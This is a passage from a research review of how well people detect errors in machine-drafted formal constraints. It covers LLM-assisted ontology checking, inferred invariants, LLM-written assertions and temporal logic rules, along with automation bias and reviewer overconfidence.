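| All | 72% | 76% | +4 (not significant) |

Without suggestions, engineers did about equally well on the questions the model got right and the six it got wrong, so those six were not especially hard for people. Unaided engineers usually answered them correctly, but the model's wrong suggestions reduced accuracy on them to below 50%.

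Participants resisted wrong suggestions about 44% of the time and failed to follow right ones about 17% of the time. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they judged the questions better before they had seen any advice.

The overall gain of four points is probably too high. If 70% of the suggestions were right, accuracy would rise from 70.9% to 71.4%, based on the first two rows. The researchers left "I don't know" answers out of their accuracy figures, which may explain the difference.

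### The break-even point

These figures give a rough answer to how good suggestions must be before they help. Let q be the share of suggestions that are right. A right suggestion adds 12.72 points of accuracy and a wrong one removes 28.07, so assistance helps on balance when

```
12.72 × q  >  28.07 × (1 − q)
        q  >  28.07 / (12.72 + 28.07)  ≈  0.69
```

One wrong suggestion cancels the benefit of about 2.2 right ones. o1-preview's suggestions were right 70% of the time, just above the break-even point, so their net effect was close to zero.

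The calculation assumes that people would react to right and wrong suggestions in the same way if the model were more or less accurate. It also assumes that future mistakes will be about as convincing as these six. It measures accuracy but not time, and it treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" as equally harmful, although a wrong "yes" can leave a gap in the finished ontology and a wrong "no" leads an engineer to repair something that works.

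The inputs are uncertain too. Lippolis and colleagues report p-values of 0.047 and 0.043 for the gain and the loss, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. But in the paired test they describe, which compares each person's accuracy, the t-value (the average difference divided by its standard error) must exceed 2.10 to pass that threshold with 19 people. The reported t-values, 2.04 and 2.09, fall just short. A second set of tests also gave p-values just under 0.05, but it treated every answer as independent although each person gave many.

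Those t-values imply standard errors of about 6 points for the gain and 13 for the loss. The break-even point would be 44% if the true gain were one standard error larger and the true loss one smaller, and 86% if the errors went the other way. The harm from wrong suggestions is probably real, since it is large and fits other research on automation bias. But 69% is a rough centre for a wide range, which makes it too uncertain for any project to use as a threshold.

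### Who took part, and what they had to judge

The study counted only five participants as experts, defined as holding at least an assistant professorship, so it provides little evidence about whether experience protects people from wrong suggestions. Some participants had worked on the ontologies years earlier, although they reported remembering little.

The ontologies were small. The researchers drew the 20 tasks from a collection in which the largest ontology had 567 axioms and half had 44 or fewer. *OntoExtend* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026) had a model extend parts of a European project's ontology, the largest of which contained 2,920 axioms. Ontology engineers rated the drafts as needing minor to moderate revision, but these ratings do not show how many errors the engineers overlooked. Searching a larger ontology by hand takes longer, which makes suggestions more valuable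 but wrong ones harder to expose.

Some of the questions were unclear. In *When CQs Go Wrong*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' comments and found repeated complaints about the question "Which resources mention an organ builder?" "Resources" meant things such as documents, but some participants searched the ontology for something financial, perhaps because similar words in several European languages can refer to money. Four questions scored above grade 10 on a standard readability formula, and participants had singled out all four as hard to understand.

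Ambiguity alone cannot explain the 28-point drop, because the same questions appeared with and without suggestions. Ambiguity may have contributed, since people who are unsure what a question means have more reason to rely on a suggested answer. Participants who lacked knowledge of a subject could judge whether an ontology was well built but not whether it described the subject accurately, and suggestions did not seem to help them judge its accuracy.

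### Useful, easier and not more accurate

Participants found the tasks slightly easier with suggestions (average difficulty 2.52, against 2.75 without). This matters because they used "I don't know" almost only for questions they found hard (3.9 on average, against 2.4 for the rest). A wrong suggestion that makes a hard question feel manageable may remove the doubt that would have led a reviewer to ask for help.

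In the final questionnaire, 63% strongly agreed that the suggestions were useful, but only 32% endorsed the yes-or-no recommendation. These answers are compatible because many participants started from the model's query and used it to find the relevant parts of the ontology, which saves a lot of searching. Others explored the ontology first and read the query afterwards.

Oddly, accuracy still rose and fell with the suggestion's correctness. Perhaps people followed the recommendation more than they realised, or perhaps the query misled them on its own by directing attention to the parts of the ontology that supported the model's view. The experiment always showed the query and the recommendation together, so it cannot separate these explanations. A third condition with the query but no "yes" or "no" would have done so, and it would be easy to add.

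Lippolis proposes running each query against the ontology before showing the recommendation, and displaying a calibrated confidence, so that suggestions marked 80% certain are right 80% of the time. The automatic check would catch queries that use nonexistent names, but not the faulty course ontology described above, where every name exists and the dates are in the wrong place. Calibrated confidence could help there if the model is less confident when it makes that kind of mistake.

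Suggestions may also slow learning. When people worked without suggestions, accuracy was higher in the second half of the session for 40% of the questions, compared with only 15% when they had suggestions. Lippolis and colleagues think early help replaces the effort people would have learned from. This is plausible, but the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.08), and a session of about an hour is too short to show much about how reviewers' skill would change over years of work.

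### Reading axioms with the intended meaning alongside

The OE-Assist participants judged whole ontologies. *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, by Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues, is closer to reviewing drafted constraints. They collected axioms that undergraduates with little technical background had written for a course, along with the students' plain-language explanations of what each axiom should mean. Of 82 axioms, 26 did not match the explanation.

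| What the student meant | What the student wrote | What the axiom allows or implies |
|---|---|---|
| A professor should work at a university | professors work *only* at universities | a professor with no job at all |
| Every famous actor plays a main character | famous actors are *the same class as* actors who play a main character | any actor who plays a main character is famous |
| At least three students attend a course | a minimum of three, attached to students instead of courses | every student attends at least three courses |

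The axiom about professors contains the same mistake as the hospital rule in which "some" became "only". In ordinary English, "professors work only at universities" suggests that they do work somewhere. A domain expert who reads the notation as if it were English will approve the axiom for the same reason the student wrote it.

Tsaneva and colleagues list another common misreading, taken from Rector and colleagues' 2004 account of teaching OWL. Beginners assume that anything an ontology leaves out is false. In OWL it is unknown, like the hospital's missing clot assessment.

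Three researchers who had taught the subject decided which axioms were wrong. After practising on 14 other axioms and agreeing on criteria, two of them independently compared each axiom with the student's explanation. Their agreement on whether the axiom matched the explanation was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected measure used in the AnIML trial. With about a third of the axioms wrong, that means they disagreed on roughly one axiom in nine. A busy clinician is unlikely to do better, because these researchers were trained, had a written statement of the intended meaning, and saw no persuasive text from a model.

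The researchers also gave the 82 axioms to four models from 2024 and early 2025, which judged between 60% and 71% of them correctly. Two had identical accuracy, 70.7%, but made very different mistakes:

| | Flawed axioms missed (of 26) | Sound axioms wrongly flagged (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 21 |

These models are not equally good advisers for reviewers who tend to follow wrong advice, although the break-even formula rates them equally. GPT-4o's errors would lead such a reviewer to approve flawed axioms, while DeepSeek's would mostly lead to unnecessary repairs. A team that wants to avoid approving flawed axioms should prefer DeepSeek, even though nearly half of its warnings are false.

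Tsaneva and colleagues also had the models explain 29 problematic axioms. All four used ontology terminology almost perfectly, but they tended to leave out important consequences of the mistake. Llama 3.3 also got consequences wrong in nine cases, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one. Tsaneva and colleagues worry that correct terminology makes the models seem more expert than they are, particularly to beginners. They did not test how people react to the explanations, but the OE-Assist results give some reason to share the concern.

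### Whether better models solve the problem

Lippolis and colleagues expect more accurate models to help engineers more than they hinder them. Their own figures support this, and newer models are very likely to beat o1-preview's 70% on these 20 questions. It is less certain how far above 70% a model would score on a particular project. In *CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark in which nine models built ontologies from competency questions, results varied more between subject areas than between models, and the models recovered explicit vocabulary more reliably than structure. Although *CQ4OE* tested generation rather than checking, a verdict on a competency question often depends on structure too, as the example of Eva's courses shows.

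The same figures lead to a less comfortable result. If people continued to react to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, accuracy would change as follows:

| Share of suggestions that are right | People alone | People who see the suggestion | The suggestion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 67% | 60% |
| 70% | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| 80% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| 95% | 71% | 81% | 95% |

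Showing reviewers the model's suggestions gives the highest accuracy only when between 69% and about 72% of the suggestions are right. Below that range, reviewers are more accurate without seeing the suggestions. Above it, the model alone is more accurate than the model with a reviewer, because reviewers reject too many right suggestions.

If a model were nearly always right, reviewers would presumably learn to trust it and overrule fewer than 17% of its right suggestions. That trust would raise overall accuracy but reduce the share of wrong suggestions they catch, and it is also harder to stay alert for rare mistakes than for common ones.

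In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less incentive to make an effort as AI gets better. To test this in hiring, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some recruiters better AI predictions than others. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. More experienced recruiters drove these effects.

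Reading résumés differs from checking ontologies, and the result does not mean that a team should choose a worse model. In the OE-Assist task, a reviewer who copied every answer from a model that was 95% right would still far outperform an unaided engineer. But that reviewer would catch none of the model's errors, and the organisation would be paying for a check that no longer took place. OE-Assist used only one model, so it cannot show how quickly reviewers shift towards copying as models improve.

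Alternatively, reviewers could answer each question before seeing the model's suggestion. In the experiment, unaided participants were right on 72% of the questions that the model got wrong, so comparing answers would have exposed most of its mistakes. But they would also have disagreed with about 30% of its right suggestions. At o1-preview's accuracy, about 42% of all questions would then need a second look, and reviewers would save no time on the first look. With a model that is 95% right, about 32% of questions would still need a second look, and the reviewer would be wrong in nearly nine in ten of those cases.

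## Programmers judging generated invariants and assertions

Programmers have been judging machine-drafted constraints since around 2000, when researchers built Daikon, a tool that infers a program's likely invariants from records of its runs. They have to decide which invariants to keep, whereas the engineers in the OE-Assist experiment judged a model's opinion of an ontology. Studies of how people choose invariants, and a 2026 experiment with model-written assertions, compared people's judgments with known answers.

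### Invariants guessed from a program's runs

Daikon records the values of a program's variables each time a procedure starts or ends. It has about three dozen patterns, such as "x is never greater than y", and fills each one with every combination of variables available at that point. It drops the candidates that the recorded values violate, which are most of them. It also drops candidates that follow from others or are supported by too little data, and reports the rest as likely invariants.

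Daikon's invariants are only "likely" because it infers them from particular runs of a program, which may not show everything the program can do. If the tests never put more than ten items in a list, Daikon may report that the list never holds more than ten.

In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) tested whether such guesses help programmers. Their 33 participants, mostly graduate students with years of programming experience, each worked on two short Java programs. They had to add annotations until ESC/Java, a tool that analyses code without running it, could confirm that the program would never crash. Some participants had no help, some found Daikon's guesses already in the code, and others used Houdini, a tool that adds provable annotations in the background.

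The researchers deliberately gave Daikon poor test runs, so between 17% and 63% of its suggestions were wrong. The tools still seemed to help. Nobody finished the hardest of the three programs, but on the other two, 69% of attempts with either tool succeeded, compared with 33% of attempts without one (p = 0.07, below the study's lenient threshold of 0.10). The tools had no measurable effect on the time people took.

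In interviews, most Daikon users said its wrong suggestions were easy to remove. ESC/Java warned them about every annotation it could not prove, so they knew where to look.

One wrong suggestion did mislead some users. In a program that groups elements into sets, each element points to a parent, and the suggestion was that a parent always has a lower number than its child. This happened to be true in the test runs and in the textbook diagrams given to participants. Some users believed it was a rule and spent time trying to get the checker to prove it. A warning from the checker means only that it has found no proof, and these users thought one existed.

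### The same job without a checker

Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, gave 30 students at two South Korean universities a similar task, using only paper printouts. Each student received one of three Java classes, annotated with 84 to 127 of Daikon's invariants, and marked each invariant correct or incorrect. The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes learning the code by writing their own invariants. They then had 24 to 42 seconds to judge each of Daikon's, depending on the group and the class.

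The students could assume that the code was right. An invariant was incorrect if some possible use of the class would violate it.

| Class | Group | Correct invariants accepted | Incorrect invariants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | graduates | 90.9% | 55.5% |
| Stack | undergraduates | 74.5% | 41.4% |
| Matrix | graduates | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| Matrix | undergraduates | 69.0% | 60.1% |
| Polynomial | graduates | 71.4% | 46.1% |
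| Polynomial | undergraduates | 68.3% | 54.7% |

On average, students misjudged 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect invariants and 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct ones. (The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the upper figure for correct invariants, but that matches none of the averages it reports.) Each row covers only three to seven students, and individual results varied widely. Among the undergraduates who had the polynomial class, one rejected 7% of the incorrect invariants and another rejected 86%.

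The simple stack class appeared in both studies, so larger programs cannot fully explain why the students struggled. One of its incorrect invariants concerns the method that reads the top item:

```
ensures (topOfStack == -1) <==> (result == null)
```

In words, the invariant is that the method returns null, Java's marker for "no object", exactly when the stack is empty. This is incorrect because a programmer can also put a null on the stack, and then the method returns null although the stack isn't empty. The invariant seems correct because the code does return null for an empty stack. Staats and colleagues give it as an example of a pattern they found among the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of students tended to misjudge.

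The two studies probably reached such different conclusions mainly because only one gave participants a checker. ESC/Java would usually warn a programmer who left a wrong annotation in place, whereas a student with a printout had to think of the null unprompted. But the studies also measured different things. Nimmer and Ernst asked people how hard it was to remove wrong suggestions, while Staats and colleagues counted the wrong ones that people missed. Nimmer and Ernst's participants were also more experienced.

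Staats and colleagues had wanted to use a checker themselves to establish the right answers, but they tried about ten and could not get any to work on these programs. Instead they ran 100,000 random tests on each class, then tested for another 24 hours with a purpose-built program. Three of them then tried to break every surviving invariant by hand. The students had about half a minute to judge each invariant.

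A checker can confirm that code satisfies a constraint, but not that the constraint expresses what anyone wanted. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several postconditions for the same method in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier confirmed that the code satisfied all of them, including one that was far too weak. Only test cases with known right and wrong results revealed the problem.

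### Giving people the counterexample

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, tested more directly whether tool support makes the difference. They reused the three Java classes and began with people working unaided. Thirty-three master's students and six professional developers each judged whether six assertions were too strict (raising an alarm about correct behaviour), too weak (missing some faulty behaviour) or neither, with at least five minutes per assertion.

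Only 29% of the answers were right, or 37% excluding the "I don't know" answers, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Extra time did not make the task easy, although sorting assertions into three categories is harder than marking them correct or incorrect.

In the next experiment, 29 other people repaired two flawed assertions in the stack class, knowing whether each was too strict or too weak. About half also used OASIs, a tool that looks for counterexamples. For a too-strict assertion, it generates a test in which the program behaves correctly but the assertion fails. For a too-weak one, it inserts a small bug into the program and the assertion still passes.

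| | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired the too-strict assertion | 15 of 15 | 6 of 14 |
| Fully repaired the too-weak assertion | 5 of 15 | 0 of 14 |

The too-strict assertion was on the method that reads the top of the stack, the same method in which the 2012 students had overlooked the null. Repairing it took about 17 minutes with the tool and 18 without.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the tool, because its users kept going until OASIs found no more flaws and the researchers scored the results by a similar method. But some of the unaided failures would count as failures under any scoring method. Of the 28 assertions repaired without the tool, two could crash the program and seven raised false alarms. Of the 30 repaired with it, none could cause a crash and three raised false alarms.

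When an assertion fails on some input, either the assertion or the program may be at fault, and Jahangirova and colleagues leave the developer to decide which. This is a much smaller question than whether the assertion holds for every possible input.

### Model-written assertions

Daikon can only describe what a program did. A language model can also use the program's documentation to propose what the program *should* do, so its postconditions are more useful for finding bugs. Lahiri reports that such postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark of large Java projects. He and others therefore hope that developers will review a few short assertions instead of pages of generated code.

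In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. They took 26 short Python functions from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of exercises for evaluating code generation. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. "Incorrect" here means too strict, so the postcondition would reject at least one correct result.

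The participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each judged about ten postconditions while viewing the function and its documentation, and could assume that the function was correct.

The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, since tossing a coin would have rejected half of the correct assertions and they rejected only 26%. But if half of the candidates were wrong, about 41% of the ones they accepted would be wrong.

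The programmers' confidence did not indicate which of their verdicts were right. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, and whether they had judged it rightly or wrongly. A team that gave a second reviewer only the assertions its programmers felt unsure about would have missed most of the errors. In the DRAGON-AI study of ontology definitions, by contrast, reviewers were better at telling human from machine work when they felt more confident.

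Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who mistakenly accepted one took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. This fits the idea that finding a flaw takes extra work, but the study did not control how long people spent, so it cannot show that slowing reviewers down would help.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may accept AI output too readily, or that finding a flaw may be harder than confirming that an assertion is right. The Daikon results give some support to the second explanation, because students in 2012 also did worse on incorrect invariants, even though Daikon is not a language model and offers no persuasive text. But people may over-trust any software. An experiment that attributed the same assertions to a colleague would help separate the two explanations.

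### The assertion that nine in ten people got wrong

The gap was largest for "common", a function that returns the elements two lists share, in order and without repeats. In the assertions below, "l1" and "l2" are the lists and "ret" is the result.

```python
# Correct: 92% recognised it
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# Incorrect: 10% recognised it
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
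                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion builds its own list of common elements and compares it with the result. Suppose l1 is [1, 1, 2] and l2 is [1, 4]. The right result is [1]. The assertion goes through l1 one element at a time:

| Element of l1 | Is it in l2? | Does it occur once in the result? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
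| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |

It ends up with [1, 1], finds that this differs from [1] and raises an alarm about a correct answer.

The condition that "value" occurs exactly once is misleading. It looks like the part that removes repeats, but it counts occurrences in the result, which has no repeats if the answer is correct. The incorrect assertion passes both worked examples in the function's documentation because neither has a repeated element in the first list. A reviewer who tried a repeat in the second list would also find nothing wrong.

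The "correct" assertion is also too weak. It accepts an empty result for any two lists, so a function that always returned one would pass. GPT-4's "strong" specification for common elements had the same flaw. The experiment counted an assertion as correct if it never raised a false alarm, however little it checked. The 92% were right by that definition, but a developer who relied on this assertion could still ship a broken function.

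Roughly 14 people judged each assertion, so the figures for single functions are rough. The 10% may well be one person in ten. Four other functions that the researchers singled out show how much the results varied:

| Function | Correct assertion recognised | Incorrect assertion recognised |
|---|---|---|
| common | 92% | 10% |
| has_close_elements | 77% | 18% |
| match_parens | 18% | 82% |
| any_int | 82% | 75% |
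| choose_num | 61% | 60% |

Most people rejected both assertions for "match_parens", and most accepted both for "common" and "has_close_elements". In these three cases, the verdict depended much more on the function than on whether the assertion was right. A large majority judged both assertions correctly only for "any_int".

The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and colleagues discuss an assertion for it that compares numbers only if their values differ, when it should compare numbers in different positions. For the list [2.0, 2.0], the function correctly returns true, but the assertion fails because it has no pair to compare.

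### How programmers reached a verdict

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more people to think aloud while judging one assertion for each of these five functions. Most read the documentation first, then checked the code against it. A common method was to look for a part of the assertion that matched each requirement in the documentation.

Reading an assertion works well for spotting a missing requirement. For example, the function "any_int" must check, among other things, that its inputs are whole numbers, and one participant saw that the incorrect assertion lacked this condition.

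Comparing the assertion with the documentation clause by clause is much less useful for "common". The documentation specifies elements that are sorted, unique and common to both lists. The incorrect assertion contains "sorted", a count that must equal 1 and a test of membership in the second list. Each requirement seems to be covered, but the mistake is in how the parts are combined.

A counterexample would expose a plausible mistake, but participants rarely started with one. They judged an assertion incorrect 29 times and worked through a failing example in 18 of these cases. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. Participants only occasionally looked for a counterexample after deciding that an assertion seemed right, as one did with the words "let me think if I can break this". A plausible mistake arouses no suspicion, so a reviewer has little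 reason to look for a counterexample. This may be why OASIs helped so much, since it produced counterexamples whether or not the developer had doubts.

Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those were wrong. Only 11 of the 50 were wrong overall, so participants did better here (78% right) than in the main experiment, even though the researchers had picked the three functions with the most lopsided results. Having to explain their reasoning may have made them more careful, which would be worth testing because asking reviewers to write down a reason takes little effort. The comparison isn't fair, though, because these ten participants had a researcher's attention, while the 86 in the main experiment filled in an online survey.

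Experience didn't seem to help. In the main experiment, neither years of programming nor skill in Python nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Staats and colleagues also found no strong link with experience or grades. Jahangirova and colleagues' study is the exception. Professionals answered 47% of its questions correctly and students 25%, but only six professionals took part, so I would not put much weight on it. Most participants in the 2026 experiment had between one and ten years of experience, and it provides little evidence about people who write formal specifications for a living.

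### Explanations in plain language

An obvious remedy is to have the model explain each assertion. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted, before collecting data, that explanations would improve accuracy, and they tested four kinds against no explanation at all. For the correct assertion about "common", these were:

| Kind | What the explanation said about the result |
|---|---|
| Exact | every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no repeats |
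| Over-specified | as above, and each element appears exactly once in both lists |
| Under-specified | every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Incorrect | it contains all the elements that the lists share |

Explanations brought no overall benefit, and even exact ones did not significantly improve how accurately people judged assertions. People spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion with an exact explanation than on one with none.

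Programmers were less accurate with under-specified explanations than with exact ones (p = 0.037), and more confident than with no explanation (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). Their accuracy was 54.3% with an under-specified explanation and 62.7% with none, but the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. The evidence that accuracy was lower than with exact explanations is not strong either, because the researchers compared several kinds of explanation without correcting for the number of tests.

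It makes sense that exact explanations help so little, because an exact explanation of a wrong assertion describes the wrong rule, and the reviewer still has to notice that it differs from the right one. An under-specified explanation can hide the difference altogether by leaving out the part that is wrong.

This is a problem for Newcomb and Ochoa's advice to give reviewers written explanations of temporal logic formulas. Their advice is meant for people who cannot read the formulas, whereas everyone in this experiment could read Python. Clinicians who know no formal notation need some explanation to judge a constraint, so having one could well be better than nothing. But they also cannot notice what the explanation omits. When Tsaneva and colleagues had models explain faulty ontology axioms, a typical fault in the explanations was leaving out important consequences.

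### Newer models and weaker assertions

Current models write better specifications than GPT-4 did. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an open 27-billion-parameter model to write them in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. With four attempts per problem, it produced at least one specification that passed both the tests and the model judges for 84% of problems, up from 14% before training.

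For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues had other recent models draft specifications and programs for 300 programming problems. All 300 passed tests and review by model judges, but the researchers then checked every part by hand and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more.

So careful experts can find mistakes that automated checks miss, but as in the AnIML trial, no errors were planted, so the detection rate is unknown. The reviewer's job is also changing. About 7% of these problems contained an error that had already got past tests and other models, whereas half of the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were wrong.

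The kind of error also matters. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives examples of recent models writing postconditions that are too weak. In one problem, the numbers in each pair must have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only checks that they are not both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. In another problem, which asks for the best rectangle, the model's postcondition accepts any valid rectangle.

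The 49% detection rate is for assertions that are too strict. Programmers tend to discover these eventually, because a correct result fails the assertion and somebody investigates. An assertion that is too weak accepts some incorrect results without failing, so a verifier may certify a faulty program.

There is less evidence on how well people spot weak assertions, and it isn't encouraging. In Jahangirova and colleagues' first experiment, participants recognised 27% of the too-weak assertions and declared 33% free of flaws. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour, then compared the ratings for correct assertions with the share of deliberately inserted bugs each one caught. The rank correlation was only 0.18, which is unlikely to be chance but is far too weak for a team to rely on the ratings to find weak assertions.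 Their conclusion that developers understand completeness intuitively therefore seems generous to me.

### Why quality ratings do not measure detection

Many studies of generated specifications ask people how good the specifications are, without recording which errors they find. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study of a tool of the same name, which writes specifications for C programs. Seventeen graduate students trained in the notation rated specifications for 14 functions from 1 to 5 on how well they captured what the function was meant to do. Each function had five specifications, four from different tools and one that the researchers had written and checked as a reference. The students did not know which was which.

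| Source | Average rating | Statements that passed verification, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 96.7% |
| Reference | 3.95 | |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 83.4% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 93.7% |
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 66.9% |

(The verification figures are for the versions of the tools that used GPT-5.)

The students rated SpecGen's output almost exactly as highly as the reference, although about one in six of its statements failed verification across the benchmark. They rated Preguss much lower, even though far fewer of its statements failed. Preguss focuses on preventing crashes, and its specifications include little about what a function is for. The ratings therefore seem to reflect how much a specification covers more than whether each statement in it is right.

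That is a reasonable way to answer the question the students received. But each rating covers a whole specification, so one false statement among several sensible ones may barely lower it. A high average could come from good drafts or lax review, as could the acceptance rate in the AnIML trial. Every tool could handle the 14 functions, so SpecGen may have made fewer mistakes on them than on the rest of the benchmark.

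Expert labels have the same weakness. Lahiri and his colleagues ran automated tests on specifications that people had already labelled for quality, and found five errors that the labellers had missed. Three were wrong labels, and two were inconsistent specifications caused by copying and pasting.

The SpecSyn researchers could have measured how well the students detected false statements with little extra work. They already had a way to check each statement with a verifier, so they could have asked the students to mark the statements they thought were false and compared the marks with the verifier's results. The verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement, so someone would have had to check the disputed cases by hand, which would have been manageable with 14 functions.

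## People checking temporal logic rules for a robot

A rule for a robot constrains everything the robot does over a stretch of time, whereas an assertion about a Python function constrains one result at a time. Many different sequences of moves can satisfy the same rule. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if such a rule is good enough. They showed 62 people rules for a player in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether a player that obeyed the rules would always win. On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly.

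### A rule that allows a loss

The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measurements and time limits to the kind of logic in the hospital example. G[0,20](x), or "always", means x holds at every step from step 0 (now) to step 20. F[0,20](x), or "eventually", means x holds at least once in that period. x can be a comparison, such as "the distance to the nearest opponent is more than one square".

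In the game, a blue player has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Here is a made-up board, smaller than a real game would need:

```
.      .      .      .      .
home   .      red    .      flag
.      .      .      .      .
```

Suppose that blue starts at home, moves one square per step or stays put, picks up the flag by reaching its square, and loses if it enters red's square or fails to bring the flag home. Somebody proposes this rule:

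```
G[0,20](not on red)  and  F[0,10](at flag)  and  F[0,20](at home)
```

In words, blue never enters red's square during the first 20 steps, is at the flag at some point in the first 10, and is at home at some point in the first 20. That sounds like a description of winning, but the following plan also satisfies it:

| Step | What blue does | Condition this satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts at home | at home within 20 steps |
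| 1–5 | goes up and along the top row, past red | |
| 6 | reaches the flag | at the flag within 10 steps |
| 7–20 | stays at the flag | never on red's square |

Blue obeys the rule and never brings the flag home. Its starting position already satisfied "at home", because "eventually" includes the present moment and puts the two visits in no particular order. A correct rule has to place one "eventually" inside the other:

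```
G[0,20](not on red)  and  F[0,10]( at flag  and  F[0,10](at home) )
```

The inner ten steps now start when blue reaches the flag, so the visit home has to come afterwards.

Siu and colleagues called a rule valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. Participants could answer that a rule was valid, that it was invalid because it allowed a loss, or that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it. The original rule above allows a loss. If its deadline for reaching the flag were five steps, no plan could satisfy it, since the shortest way around red takes six. (In strict logic, an impossible rule does guarantee a win, because no plan satisfies it and loses. That is why the experiment needed a separate answer for it.)

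### The experiment

Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers emailed formal-methods groups to recruit experts. Everyone learned the game and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged a random 30 of 60 cases. Each case paired a starting position with a rule, which appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants received $5, another $0.67 for each correct answer, and a $25 bonus for the highest score.

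The average score was 13.6 out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so people understood something. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants classified most of the valid rules correctly, but they got most of the invalid rules, those that allowed a loss, wrong, and by a wider margin. Since they were right on more than half of the valid rules, the overall average implies that they classified fewer than 40% of the invalid ones correctly.

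This slightly overstates the problem for a reviewer. When a rule allowed a loss, answering that no plan could satisfy it counted as wrong, although a reviewer who believed that would still have rejected the rule. Still, the programmers who judged model-written assertions showed a similar imbalance.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. On the small board, it is easy to find a winning plan, such as going around red, taking the flag and returning the same way. That plan satisfies the faulty rule, but finding it doesn't show whether the other plans that satisfy the rule also win. A single losing plan that satisfies the rule would show that the rule is faulty, but a person would have to search for it among up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of moves, given five options at each of 20 steps.

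The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not record how people reasoned. The researchers also mention a general tendency to affirm statements, which would produce the same results. Participants did not know how many of the rules were bad, unlike reviewers who have learned to trust a model.

### Plain English did not help, and experts were overconfident

Participants preferred the English text to the formulas and trees, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The length of a rule and the depth of its nesting also had no detectable effect, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex rules. All the rules were fairly simple, with 17 to 49 symbols, and most real robots would need more complicated ones.

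People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, so familiarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks. Participants rated their own familiarity, but the researchers lowered a rating if the participant's explanation showed a misunderstanding. Some, for example, had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. But as with the programmers, confidence was not a useful way to tell which answers needed a second opinion.

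Researchers in this field often describe temporal logic as "interpretable", meaning that people can understand a system's behaviour from its formulas. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim and found 25. Three cited social-science research to support it, and none of the 25 had tested it on anyone except the authors.

### Recurrent misreadings

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the operators. Greenman and colleagues catalogued the errors their participants made with LTL and found that they made fewer when reading it than when writing it.

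One common error is to supply an "always" that isn't there. The researchers asked people to put this formula about a red light into English, where X means "at the next moment":

```
Red → X(X(X(Red)))
```

The formula applies only to the first moment. If the light is on then, it is on again three moments later. About 17 of the study's 29 researchers saw this question, and four of them read the formula as a rule for the whole history. So did four of the 11 students in the final round. If a model drafted the hospital rule without its opening G ("always"), the rule would cover only a patient admitted at the first moment, but a reviewer who mentally added the "always" would approve it.

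People also misread "until". The formula "x U y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students in one round and nine of the 11 in another showed signs of believing that y might never happen. Under the hospital rule, "no review until both assessments are on record", the record of an admitted patient who never receives the assessments breaks the rule, even if no consultant ever visits. A reader with this misconception would think the record complies.

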